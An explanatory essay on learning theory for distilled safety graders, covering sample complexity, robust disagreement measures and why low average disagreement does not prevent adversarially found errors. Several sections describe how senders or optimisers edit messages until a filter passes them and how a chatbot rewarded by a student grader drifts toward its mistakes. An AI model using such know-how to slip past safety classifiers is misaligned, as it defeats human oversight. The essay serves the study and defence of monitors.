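# Whether a distilled safety grader can learn to agree with its teacher on adversarially chosen inputs

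## What is a distilled safety grader, and what is it asked to learn?

A safety grader is a program that reads a message to a language model, or the model's reply, and labels it safe or unsafe. Most graders now in use are language models themselves. A typical one, Meta's Llama Guard, reads a list of hazards together with the message and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the hazards it found. Companies use graders to filter what goes into and comes out of chatbots, and researchers use them to measure how often an attack on a chatbot works.

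A distilled safety grader, called the student, is a smaller or faster classifier trained to reproduce the verdicts of an existing safety grader, called the teacher.

The main reason to want a distilled copy is to reduce delay and cost, since a filter runs on every message. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production filter for AI agents, requires nine in ten calls to take less than 100 milliseconds. Large graders are much slower than that. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), Jeon, Medler and colleagues timed the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on a server with eight graphics processors. It took a median of 718 milliseconds per conversation and processed 1.31 conversations a second. On the same server, a student with 150 million parameters took 3.6 milliseconds and processed 245 a second. The server rents for $22.03 an hour, but the student can also run on a machine without a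 graphics processor that rents for $0.25 an hour.

A teacher can be slow because of the reasoning it writes out as well as its size. The teacher in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) writes a case for the prompt being safe, a case for it being unsafe and a comparison of the two before it gives a verdict. The student skips the writing and runs 19.4 times faster on single prompts. Some operators must also run the filter on their own ordinary hardware, perhaps because messages aren't allowed to leave the building, and on that hardware a grader with billions of parameters needs seconds per message.

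### From recorded verdicts to a student

Building a student takes four steps, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) documents for one project. First, the researchers collected roughly 97,000 prompts from public datasets, including jailbreak attempts, toxic comments and harmless chat. Second, they chose the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from several candidate graders and recorded its verdicts on the prompts, which took about 7.9 hours at 3.4 prompts a second. Third, they trained six students on those verdicts, ranging from a word-counting model to a language model with half a billion parameters. Finally, they tested the students on inputs that none of them had seen in training.

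Some graders give different verdicts on the same message from one call to the next. The grader in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano, always samples its output with some randomness, so the paper stores one verdict per message and reuses it. This makes the grader a fixed function from messages to verdicts, as most of the theory below assumes. A grader can also be a committee. Jeon and colleagues trained their students on the majority vote of seven graders.

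Some students learn from a corrected version of the teacher's verdicts rather than its raw output. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues overrode the verdicts on 1,711 rows of synthetic personal data, a category their teacher tends to miss. Islam and colleagues left out the teacher's verdict wherever it contradicted the dataset's own label.

Jeon and colleagues had sixteen chatbots answer the same questions, and put all the answers to a given question in either the training set or the test set. A random split would have put one chatbot's answer to a question in the training set and another's in the test set, so a student could have scored well by remembering the question.

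There is also the matter of what to compare the student with. da Cruz Filho and colleagues scored theirs against labels that the teacher had no part in, on the grounds that a benchmark with the teacher's labels would measure only agreement with the teacher. For someone who wants to stop harmful prompts, that is the right worry. Their teacher let about a quarter of the harmful test prompts through, and a perfect copy would do the same. But whether a student can replace a grader is a question about agreement, and there the teacher's own verdicts are the right reference. Write g for the grader, h for the student and D for the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different messages turn up in ordinary use. The average disagreement is then

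P[h(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn at random from D.

Engineers usually judge a student by how often it agrees with the grader on held-out inputs. This test needs no human labels, only more calls to the grader, and a few thousand inputs give strong statistical evidence. If the average disagreement were 0.1%, the chance of finding no disagreements in 3,000 fresh inputs would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. Finding none therefore rules out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the student's architecture or training. This holds as long as the test inputs are drawn independently from D and were not used to build the student.

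Problems arise when someone chooses inputs after the student has been trained. A person can reword a blocked request until the student passes it. An optimiser can do the same automatically, by trying thousands of small edits and keeping the ones that help. A developer can also train a chatbot with the student's verdict as its reward, which pushes the chatbot towards whatever the student wrongly passes. In each case the inputs depend on the student's mistakes, unlike the held-out inputs.

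If a student disagrees with its teacher on an average of exactly 0.1% of ordinary messages, someone who draws 10,000 of those messages from D can expect to find ten disagreements, and has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who edits messages can also reach strings that almost never appear in ordinary traffic. The student could disagree with the teacher on all of those strings without visibly changing its held-out score.

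### Learning from random examples

Learning theory has a fairly complete account of the case where inputs arrive at random, and everything later in the subject departs from it. As a toy example, suppose that all that matters about a message is x, the share of its words that come from a list of violent terms, which lies between 0 and 1. The grader outputs "unsafe" when x is 0.6 or more. To keep the arithmetic easy, let D be uniform, so that every value of x is equally common.

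A label is the verdict attached to an input. For example, a message at 0.7 has the label "unsafe". The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that training selects from. Here it could be all thresholds, one for each cut-off t. For a neural network, it is every function the architecture can compute under some setting of its weights.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule of choosing a member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the training set has safe messages at 0.2 and 0.5 and unsafe ones at 0.65 and 0.9, any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.65 makes no errors, and ERM may return any of them. Ordinary neural network training approximates this rule.

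The example also shows why we can't require a perfect student. The training data leave the stretch between 0.5 and 0.65 undetermined, and an unlucky sample would leave a wider gap. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allows for both the gap and the unlucky sample. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, its error is at most ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least nineteen training sets in twenty must yield a student that errs on at most one input in a hundred. The learner must meet this standard for every possible distribution D, without knowing which one the inputs come from.

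If a student learning a threshold puts its cut-off at the lowest unsafe training example, it errs only between 0.6 and that point. Its error can exceed ε only if all m training examples missed the slice of probability ε just above 0.6, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^m, at most e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the required number of examples, m = ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 300 for the values above.

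Richer classes need more examples, and the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures how rich a class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning labels to them, some member of the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but no threshold can label the lower of two points unsafe and the higher one safe, so d = 1. Intervals output "unsafe" between two end points and "safe" elsewhere. They can label two points in all four ways, but no interval can label three points in a row unsafe, safe, unsafe, so d = 2. A linear rule, which adds up n weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, has d = n + 1.

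So far the grader was itself a threshold, so some student in the class could match it exactly. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. Suppose instead that the grader outputs "unsafe" only between 0.4 and 0.9, because messages above 0.9 are mostly word lists, which it passes. No threshold can match this grader exactly, and the best one, at 0.4, disagrees with it on the top tenth of messages. This is the agnostic case, where the learner can only aim to do nearly as well as the best student in the class, so the target becomes a disagreement of at most 0.1 + ε. A student a thousandth of its teacher's size is almost certainly in the agnostic case.

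A proper learner must return a member of the class, while an improper one may return something else. For example, the majority vote of the intervals 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 to 0.7, and 0.2 to 0.6 outputs "unsafe" from 0.2 to 0.3 and again from 0.5 to 0.6. No single interval does that, so a learner that returns this vote is improper with respect to intervals. For ordinary inputs, such votes aren't necessary. As Montasser (2023) recalls in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and then ERM, which is proper, is enough.

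### How many examples the classical theory asks for

Up to constant factors, the baseline is

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε examples in the realizable case, and

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² examples in the agnostic case.

The square arises in the agnostic case because every candidate student makes mistakes, so the learner can't eliminate one for a single mistake, as it can in the realizable case. Instead, it has to distinguish an error rate of, say, 10% from one of 11%. An average over m examples fluctuates by roughly 1/√m, so m has to be on the order of 1/ε² before a gap of ε is detectable.

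Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled the realizable formula by constructing a learner that attains it. The general guarantee for ERM has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d. Hanneke's learner removes that factor by taking a majority vote of classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, so voting has a small advantage even in the realizable case. Two results from 1989 had already shown that any learner needs at least the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, at least for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100.

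For a student that is a linear rule on 1,000 features (d = 1,001), with ε and δ both set to 0.01, the realizable formula gives (1,001 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 100,000 examples, and the agnostic formula gives about 10 million. At the 3.4 verdicts a second that da Cruz Filho and colleagues got from their grader, labelling would take a little over eight hours in the realizable case and 34 days in the agnostic one. The constants in these formulas are loose, so the number of examples needed for a particular problem could be far from 100,000. The 1989 lower limit for the realizable case is only 3,125.

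For larger students, the formulas are no longer useful as forecasts. The word-counting student of da Cruz Filho and colleagues has 200,000 features. If those features could vary freely, the realizable formula would require 20 million examples. The student had 75,022, and its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was still 0.53 on the main test set against the teacher's 0.56, though it raised far more false alarms. The formulas have to cover the worst distribution anyone could construct, and real prompts are easier than that. The formulas are still useful for comparing how much more data a problem needs, in the worst case, when one of its conditions changes.

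A fixed grader's verdicts contain no noise, even if it lies outside the student's class, but this doesn't always remove the 1/ε² factor from the number of examples needed. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) showed that the number depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members differ. If K is infinite, some classes still need on the order of d/ε² examples. If K is finite, about K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε are enough, ignoring logarithms and the terms in δ. The learner that achieves this runs ERM and also keeps a lookup table of every verdict it saw in training.

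The new bound is little help for text. It improves on d/ε² only while K is below d/ε³, which is about a billion in the linear example. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word messages, and two linear rules can easily differ on a sizeable share of them, so a distilled grader will probably learn at the agnostic rate.

### The inputs an adversary can reach

The perturbation set U(x) contains every input that an adversary may substitute for x, including x itself. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) point out in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that if U(x) contains only x, the problem is ordinary learning.

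In the toy example, suppose that the grader's cut-off is 0.6, the student's is 0.61, and a sender can move x by up to 0.05 in either direction by adding or cutting harmless words. The grader and student disagree only on messages between the two cut-offs, which make up 1% of messages. But a sender can move any message between 0.55 and 0.66 into that gap, so 11% of ordinary messages can be turned into disagreements. This elevenfold increase comes entirely from the sender's freedom to edit, since the student has not changed.

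For real text, people have used several kinds of perturbation set, the mildest of which changes only the presentation. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite chatbot replies as bullet points, news or a story. These changes have almost no effect on human judgements of harm, but the story version made some graders miss many more unsafe replies.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses a slightly broader set of perturbations, requiring a grader to give a reply and all its paraphrases the same label. In its example of a failure, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." got a safety score of 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." got 0.41, which counts as unsafe. A language model wrote most of the paraphrases, and the same model then removed those that had changed the meaning, so a fallible classifier determines which paraphrases belong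 in the set.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) considers an adversary who can add text to a harmful prompt, up to a fixed total length, by attaching a string to the end, inserting a block inside it, or scattering tokens (the word fragments that language models read) throughout. The defence deletes possible additions and runs a filter on what remains, so if the filter catches the bare prompt, the defence also catches that prompt with any permitted addition.

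These sets differ greatly in size. Pinneri and Louizos wrote two of theirs by hand, with 15 to 18 paraphrases each, few enough for a student's developers to check every one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens, far too many to check individually. An added sentence can also change the meaning of a message, and with it the grader's own verdict.

The classical bounds all assume that the inputs a student receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. An adversary who picks from U(x) after training breaks that assumption, even if every x is still drawn at random. Which of these bounds still hold when an adversary chooses the input?

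## When does a disagreement on a chosen input count as an error?

Suppose a sender edits a message x into z, and the student labels z "safe". Whether that is an error depends on what we compare the label with. Some papers use the correct label of the original message, some use the correct label of the edited message, and some use the student's own label for the original. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the literature by this choice and showed that it can greatly change how robust a classifier looks.

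If the grader g supplies the correct labels and x is drawn from D, the three measures are:

Robust risk = P[h(z) ≠ g(x) for some z in U(x)]

Robust disagreement = P[h(z) ≠ g(z) for some z in U(x)]

Prediction change = P[h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x)]

Robust risk requires the original label to hold for every permitted edit. Robust disagreement requires the student and the grader to agree on every permitted edit, whatever verdict the grader gives. Prediction change measures whether the student's verdict stays the same under those edits and doesn't involve the grader.

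Both quantities have other common names. Diochnos and colleagues call robust risk "corrupted-instance" risk and robust disagreement "error-region" risk. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues call them "constant-in-the-ball" and "exact-in-the-ball" risk, where the ball is the set of inputs within a fixed number of edits of x.

### How the measures come apart

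Take the toy example again, with the grader's cut-off at 0.6 and a sender who can move x by up to 0.05. Three possible students get these scores:

| Student | Average disagreement | Robust risk | Robust disagreement | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy (cut-off 0.6) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cut-off 0.61 | 1% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Always "safe" | 40% | 40% | 45% | 0% |

The perfect copy has a robust risk of 10%, the same as the student with the wrong cut-off. Suppose a sender moves a message from 0.58, which the grader labels "safe", to 0.62, which it labels "unsafe". The copy also outputs "unsafe", and robust risk counts this as an error because the original label was "safe". A sender can flip the grader's verdict on any message between 0.55 and 0.65 by moving it, so a perfect copy is counted as wrong on all of them.

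A useless student can even have a lower robust risk than a perfect copy of the grader. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) proves this for rules that output "unsafe" only when every feature on a list is present. Suppose the list has three features, each present in half of all messages independently of the others, and a sender can add or remove one feature. The grader outputs "unsafe" on one message in eight, and removing any listed feature flips that verdict. Another three in eight lack exactly one feature, and adding it flips the verdict to "unsafe". A single edit can therefore flip the verdict on half of all messages, so a perfect copy has a robust risk of 50%. A student that always outputs "safe" is wrong only on the one message in eight that the grader labels "unsafe", so its robust risk is 12.5%.

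The contrast is greatest when U(x) contains every possible input. Any student that uses both verdicts then has a robust risk of 100%, because the sender can always find an input that gets the wrong verdict. Only a student that always gives the same verdict can do better. In the toy example, one that always answers "safe" has a robust risk of 40%. Robust disagreement is 0% for an exact copy of the grader and 100% for every other student, including one that differs from the grader on a single input.

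Robust risk can also greatly understate how often a sender can make a student disagree with the grader it imitates. Suppose messages have 100 independent features, each present half the time. The grader outputs "unsafe" when ten particular features are all present, while the student does so only when all 100 are. They disagree on about one message in 1,024, or 0.1%. Now suppose a sender can change up to five features. About 62% of messages lack at most five of the grader's ten, so the sender can add the missing ones and make the grader output "unsafe" while the student still outputs "safe". The robust disagreement is therefore 62%. But the robust risk is still 0.1%, because the grader labeled nearly all of those messages "safe" before the change, and the student still labels them "safe" after it.

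Measuring prediction change also misses the problem. By a formula of Diochnos and colleagues, altering this student's verdict takes 50 feature changes on average, but about five are enough to reach an input where the student disagrees with the grader. The student's verdicts are very stable, but they are wrong on most of the inputs that matter.

### When the measures agree

If the grader gives every permitted edit z in U(x) the same verdict as x, so that g(z) = g(x), then robust risk and robust disagreement are equal. Prediction change equals them too if the student is also correct on the original messages. More generally, if q is the share of messages for which the grader's verdict changes somewhere in U(x), robust risk and robust disagreement differ by at most q, because they can only differ on those messages. In the toy example q is 10%, and the gap for the perfect copy is the full 10%.

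Pinneri and Louizos measured q for six guard models, using machine-written paraphrases. Among replies that a model had confidently scored as safe, between 0.06% and 0.80% had at least one paraphrase that flipped the label. Among those confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75% did. The unsafe figures probably come from small groups (one of them, 35.71%, is what 5 replies out of 14 would give), but all six are high. For guards that judge the actions of AI agents, however, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* that across six kinds of English rewording, no general-purpose model's flip rate exceeded its own noise by more than 1.4 percentage points.

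So the choice of measure may hardly matter for light rewording of clearly safe text, but it does matter for borderline and unsafe text, and when senders can add whole sentences.

The grader's instructions are also part of g. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions with the same meaning, and its safety verdicts changed substantially. One set addressed it as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another as a "seasoned content safety specialist". If a developer rewords the grader's prompt after training the student, the target changes, and some later disagreements will be due to the new prompt.

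### Imitation and catching harm

Robust disagreement is the right measure of imitation, because a perfect copy of the teacher scores zero even if the teacher is unstable or often mistaken.

When the goal is to catch harm, robust risk can count errors that robust disagreement misses. Suppose the teacher flags a harmful request but passes a paraphrase of it. A faithful student passes the paraphrase too. Robust disagreement then counts no error, although the harmful request gets through, while robust risk correctly counts one. For this goal, the label of the original request x should come from a source other than the teacher, as in ordinary testing for harm.

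Robust risk counts errors correctly, though, only if every edit in U(x) leaves the message as harmful as it was. Inserting one word turns "how do I make a bomb" into "how do I make a bath bomb", and a filter that still blocks the request is making a mistake. Gourdeau gives an example from images, where small changes rarely turn a photograph of a boat into one of a dog but can easily turn some handwritten digits into others.

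*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a way to measure stability without giving the correct classifier a robustness penalty. It requires a constant verdict around x only as far out as an ideal reference classifier's verdict stays constant. For imitation, the grader could be the reference, but the measure would still ignore disagreements beyond the grader's own boundary, such as those in the 100-feature example.

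Prediction change is the easiest measure to compute, since it needs no labels and no calls to the grader. But a student that gives every input the same score does perfectly on it, and training can drift in that direction. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give each paraphrase the average score of its group, labels often flipped less than with their other methods. This was partly because scores had moved towards "safe" overall, and accuracy on a benchmark with human labels fell.

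Robust disagreement is the hardest to measure. Measuring robust risk requires only one verdict per message, g(x), which a distillation dataset already contains. Checking robust disagreement directly requires g(z) for every edit z, so the developer has to call the grader many more times.

This difference helps explain why most theorems about robust learning concern robust risk. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) surveys earlier guarantees, all of which use robust risk, and proves that some problems need exponentially many examples under the error-region definition. A guarantee about robust risk applies to imitation only to the extent that the grader's verdict is constant on U(x).

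### Why a low average disagreement is not enough

Robust disagreement is never below average disagreement, because U(x) includes x itself, but there is no general limit on how far above it can be. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with two simple rules. One outputs the value of the first feature and the other outputs the value of the second, and these two features are always equal in ordinary inputs.

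For example, a teacher might flag every message that names a weapon, while its student flags every message that contains a threat. If ordinary messages always contain both or neither, the average disagreement is zero. But a sender who can add or remove one of the two can produce a disagreement from any message, so the robust disagreement is 100%. More data from D or a larger held-out test would not help, because the two rules agree on every ordinary message.

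That example depends on the ordinary inputs never including a message with only one of the two features. But a low average disagreement is not enough even if D covers every possible input, at least when the inputs are long strings of random bits.

### A worked example with 1,000 random bits

Let each input be a string of 1,000 independent bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Let E be the set of strings on which the student and the grader disagree, and suppose E has a probability of 1%. Let dist(x) be the smallest number of bit flips that turns x into a member of E, and let a be the average of dist(x) over all strings.

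The argument uses McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) states it in the form needed here. The inequality applies to any function of n independent coordinates that changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes. The chance that such a function falls b or more below its average is at most e^(−2b²/n), and the same bound holds for b or more above.

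Flipping one bit of x changes dist(x) by at most 1, so the inequality applies. Every string in E has dist(x) = 0, which is a below the average. The probability of E therefore can't exceed the limit for b = a:

0.01 ≤ e^(−2a²/1000), which gives a ≤ √(1000 × ln(100) / 2) ≈ 48.

So the average string is at most about 48 flips from a disagreement. Setting b = 48 in the upper bound gives a chance of at most e^(−2 × 48²/1000), or about 1%, that dist(x) is 48 or more above its average. At least 99% of strings are therefore within about 96 flips of a disagreement. If U(x) lets the sender flip 96 bits, which is fewer than one in ten, an average disagreement of 1% becomes a robust disagreement of at least 99%.

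The calculation does not depend on how the student works, how much data it had, or what E looks like. Diochnos and colleagues also worked out the exact worst case for the attacker. The hardest sets to reach are balls around a single string, such as all strings with at most about 463 ones. Even then, strings are on average only about 37 flips away, and 99% are within about 74.

Reducing the average disagreement helps little against an attacker. If E had a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the same calculation would give an average distance of at most 83 flips. Making disagreement ten thousand times rarer therefore less than doubles the limit. Longer inputs are more vulnerable in relative terms, because the limit grows only with the square root of the length. With 100,000 bits and a 1% disagreement, it is about 480 flips, or less than half a percent of the string.

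Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. In a space with many independent coordinates, almost every point is close to any set that isn't tiny. The same limits hold for biased bits, and for a message of 1,000 words if each word is drawn independently, with word substitutions instead of flips. The nearby errors are also practical to find, since *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a polynomial-time attack for all inputs with independent coordinates.

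### Why real text need not behave like random bits

The words of a real message are not independent. Most of a sentence constrains the rest, and almost no string of words is text that anyone would write. The form of McDiarmid's inequality above assumes independence, so it does not apply to real messages.

Without independence, the conclusion can fail. Suppose 99% of inputs are the string of 1,000 zeros, 1% are the string of 1,000 ones, and the student and grader disagree only on the string of ones. The average disagreement is again 1%. But a sender who starts from the string of zeros has to flip all 1,000 bits to reach a disagreement, so if the sender is allowed only 96 flips, the robust disagreement is still 1%.

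Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove a general version of this for inputs that are points in space. If the examples of each class lie mostly in a small region, and the regions of different classes are far enough apart, then a robust classifier exists. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility results, which apply to inputs that are spread fairly evenly. However, the proof doesn't provide a general method for finding the robust classifier, and a grader's safe and unsafe messages may not be far apart, since many harmful requests differ from harmless ones by a few words.

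Some evidence from images suggests that errors can be much harder for an attacker to reach in real data than in random bits. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched for a hard-to-reach set of errors in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They found a region containing about 5% of the images, and only 6.3% were inside it or within reach of it when every pixel could shift by up to 8/255 of its range. The best figure from an earlier method was 18%. So the distribution of these images doesn't force a classifier with a 5% error rate to be fragile. A trained network's errors may still be much easier to reach than this region, and changing pixel values is quite unlike rewriting a sentence.

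Real text could also be worse than random bits. In the random-bit example, an edited string is as ordinary as the original, so the held-out test samples from the same strings an attacker can reach. With real text, a misspelling or a line of code can take a message outside ordinary traffic, so one edit could be enough to cause a disagreement, as it was with the weapon and the threat.

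## Does agreement on chosen inputs need more training examples?

In the worst case, agreement on chosen inputs does not need more training examples if the goal is low robust risk and the learner may be improper. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that the classical number of examples is enough, up to a constant factor. On a particular problem, though, a robust student can need far more examples than one that only has to be accurate on ordinary inputs.

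These guarantees concern robust risk, so they apply to imitation only where the permitted edits don't change the grader's verdict. When edits can change the verdict, random examples alone may not be enough, given the exponential lower bound of Diochnos and colleagues.

### A problem where robustness costs more

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. Each input is a list of n numbers, and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Coordinate j has mean θ_j in class +1 and −θ_j in class −1. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate, so the inputs form two round clouds centred at θ and −θ, which statisticians call a mixture of two spherical Gaussians. The learner doesn't know θ, whose coordinates are about 1 in size.

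The noise can be much larger than 1, which makes any single coordinate very weakly correlated with the label, but one training example is still enough for a good ordinary classifier. The classifier's weights, w, are the training example multiplied by its label. To classify a new input, it multiplies each of the input's coordinates by the matching coordinate of w, adds the products, and outputs the sign of the total.

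This works because the clues add up and the noise mostly cancels. For an input of class +1, each coordinate contributes about 1 on average, so the clues total about n. The noise terms have both signs, so their sum is typically around σ²√n. If σ is a small enough multiple of the fourth root of n, that sum is well below n, and the error is at most 1%.

If an adversary can shift every coordinate by up to r, the best attack moves each one against the sign of its weight in w, which lowers the total by r times the sum of the absolute weights. With only one training example, those weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 0.8σ, so the adversary can lower the total by about 0.8rσn. Once rσ is much above 1, that is more than the clues add to the total.

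For example, with n = 10,000, σ = 6.5, r = 0.25 and every θ_j equal to 1, the total for a new input of class +1 averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 4,300. The classifier therefore misclassifies about 1% of ordinary inputs. The absolute weights sum to about 52,500, and the adversary can lower the total by a quarter of that, about 13,100. The robust risk is about 77%.

More training examples help because averaging m of them shrinks the noise in w to σ/√m. The attack stops working when rσ/√m is small enough, so m has to be on the order of r²σ², or r²√n when σ is a fixed multiple of the fourth root of n. In the example, six training examples bring the robust risk down to about 1%. With 100 million coordinates, and σ raised to 65 so that one example still gives about 1% ordinary error, the same calculation gives about 200 training examples.

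No learner can avoid this growth. Schmidt and colleagues proved this by treating θ as random and working out what a learner can infer about it from m examples. If m is small, the best estimate of θ has small coordinates, because most of what the learner saw could be noise. Once every coordinate is at most r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the estimate from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Given only the m examples, the two classes then have exactly the same distribution, so any classifier learned from those examples has an expected robust risk of about one half or more, which is no better than always answering +1.

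The estimate's coordinates are roughly √m/σ in size, but the largest of n such coordinates is bigger by a factor that grows with √(log n), which introduces a logarithm into the bound. The proof shows that learning fails whenever m is at most r²σ²/(8 ln n), so the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as √n/log n for a fixed r. The constants are loose, and in the case with 10,000 coordinates the limit is 0.04 examples, which is too small to rule anything out.

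The adversary in this proof needs access to the training examples but not to the student. The same shift works on every input in a class and against every learning method, including voting methods and neural networks.

### A problem where robustness is free

Schmidt and colleagues also gave a model where robustness needs no extra training examples, provided the student isn't linear. In this Bernoulli model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. One example again gives an ordinary error of at most 1%, as long as τ is at least a constant times 1/n^(1/4).

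Linear classifiers again need more examples to resist shifts in the input. At the weakest bias for which one example suffices on unshifted inputs, they need on the order of √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to resist shifts of about τ per coordinate. Against shifts larger than 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least one in six, however much data it was trained on.

A student that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 avoids the problem. Rounding removes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is still enough. A text filter that corrects spelling before classifying a message uses the same idea against a sender who can only misspell words, but this works only if the correction restores the original word.

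Schmidt and colleagues trained image classifiers adversarially to see whether real data behave like either model. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training image and the network learns to label the altered version correctly. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted its altered training images almost perfectly. It labelled about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47% of altered ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy on altered test images was about 90%.

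They then repeated the training on subsets of different sizes and kept the best result for each size. On both of these collections, and on a third collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching it without an attack. Adding a rounding layer to the network greatly reduced the number needed for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. It made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

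These 2018 experiments used one training method, so they can't show whether there was too little data or the method was weak. Adversarial training approximates robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which can fail even when another learner succeeds.

### The worst case over all distributions

For seven years, the best bound for robust learning that held for every distribution was the one that Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019. Ignoring logarithms, it was

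(d × d* + log(1/δ)) / ε examples in the realizable case, and

(d × d* + log(1/δ)) / ε² examples in the agnostic case.

Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of verdicts occurs on some input. For intervals on a line, d* = 2. Two partly overlapping intervals allow all four combinations, since an input can lie in both, in neither, or in either one alone. Three intervals would need eight combinations, but their six end points cut the line into at most seven pieces, each with a single combination.

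For many classes d* is close to d, but for some it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. A class with d = 10 can have d* = 2,047, so the 2019 bound could be about two thousand times the classical one. Even for linear rules, where d* is about the same as d, the 2019 bound grows with d² instead of d.

That bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that robust learning needs that many examples. The lower bound in the same paper used a different quantity, the robust shattering dimension, which is never larger than d. This left a wide gap between the lower bound, which was at most d, and the upper bound, which was exponential in d. In 2022 the same three authors conjectured that the true answer was on the order of d.

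Montasser proved the realizable case in August 2026, and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved both cases independently in September. Up to constant factors, the numbers of examples that suffice are now

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε in the realizable case, and

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² in the agnostic case.

These are the formulas for ordinary learning. They can't be improved in general, because they also cover the case where the adversary makes no changes, which is ordinary learning. Montasser's paper also has an agnostic bound, but with an extra factor of the squared logarithm of the sample size.

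So in the worst case, an improper learner needs at most a constant factor more training examples to learn robustly than to learn without robustness. Both papers use a vote of classifiers from the class, and d* now affects only how many classifiers the vote may need.

The new bounds don't depend on the size of the perturbation set. An earlier guarantee for adversaries with at most k options per message required about d log(k)/ε examples. With 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings, log(k) is about 207, and the new bounds remove that factor.

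Hanneke and Shaeiri also have a more precise agnostic bound, which is useful for distillation. Let R be the lowest robust risk of any classifier in the class. Then the number of examples, again up to a constant, is

(R/ε² + 1/ε) × (d + log(1/δ)).

For the earlier linear student with 1,000 features, with ε and δ both 0.01, the standard agnostic formula gives about 10 million examples. The sharper formula gives about 200,000 if the best linear rule has a robust risk of 1%, and 1.1 million if that risk is 10%. To avoid most of the agnostic penalty, the student's class must contain a good match for the teacher, but not necessarily a perfect one.

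The theorems bound the number of training examples needed but not the computation. The learners rely on RERM, which has to find a classifier that stays accurate under every permitted edit of its training messages, and with 10⁹⁰ endings nobody can check them all. The guarantee is also relative to R. If every classifier in the class has a robust risk of at least 30%, the theorems guarantee only about 31%, and more data won't bring it much lower.

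### How both results can be true

The two results compare different things. Schmidt and colleagues compared ordinary and robust learning on one family of distributions, where ordinary learning happens to need very few examples. The 2026 papers compared the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest one for robust learning.

Linear classifiers with 10,000 features show the difference. Their VC dimension is about 10,000, and the square root of 10,000 is 100. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε, the numbers of examples grow like this:

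| Inputs | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds | 1 | 100 |
| Worst case over all distributions | 10,000 | 10,000 |

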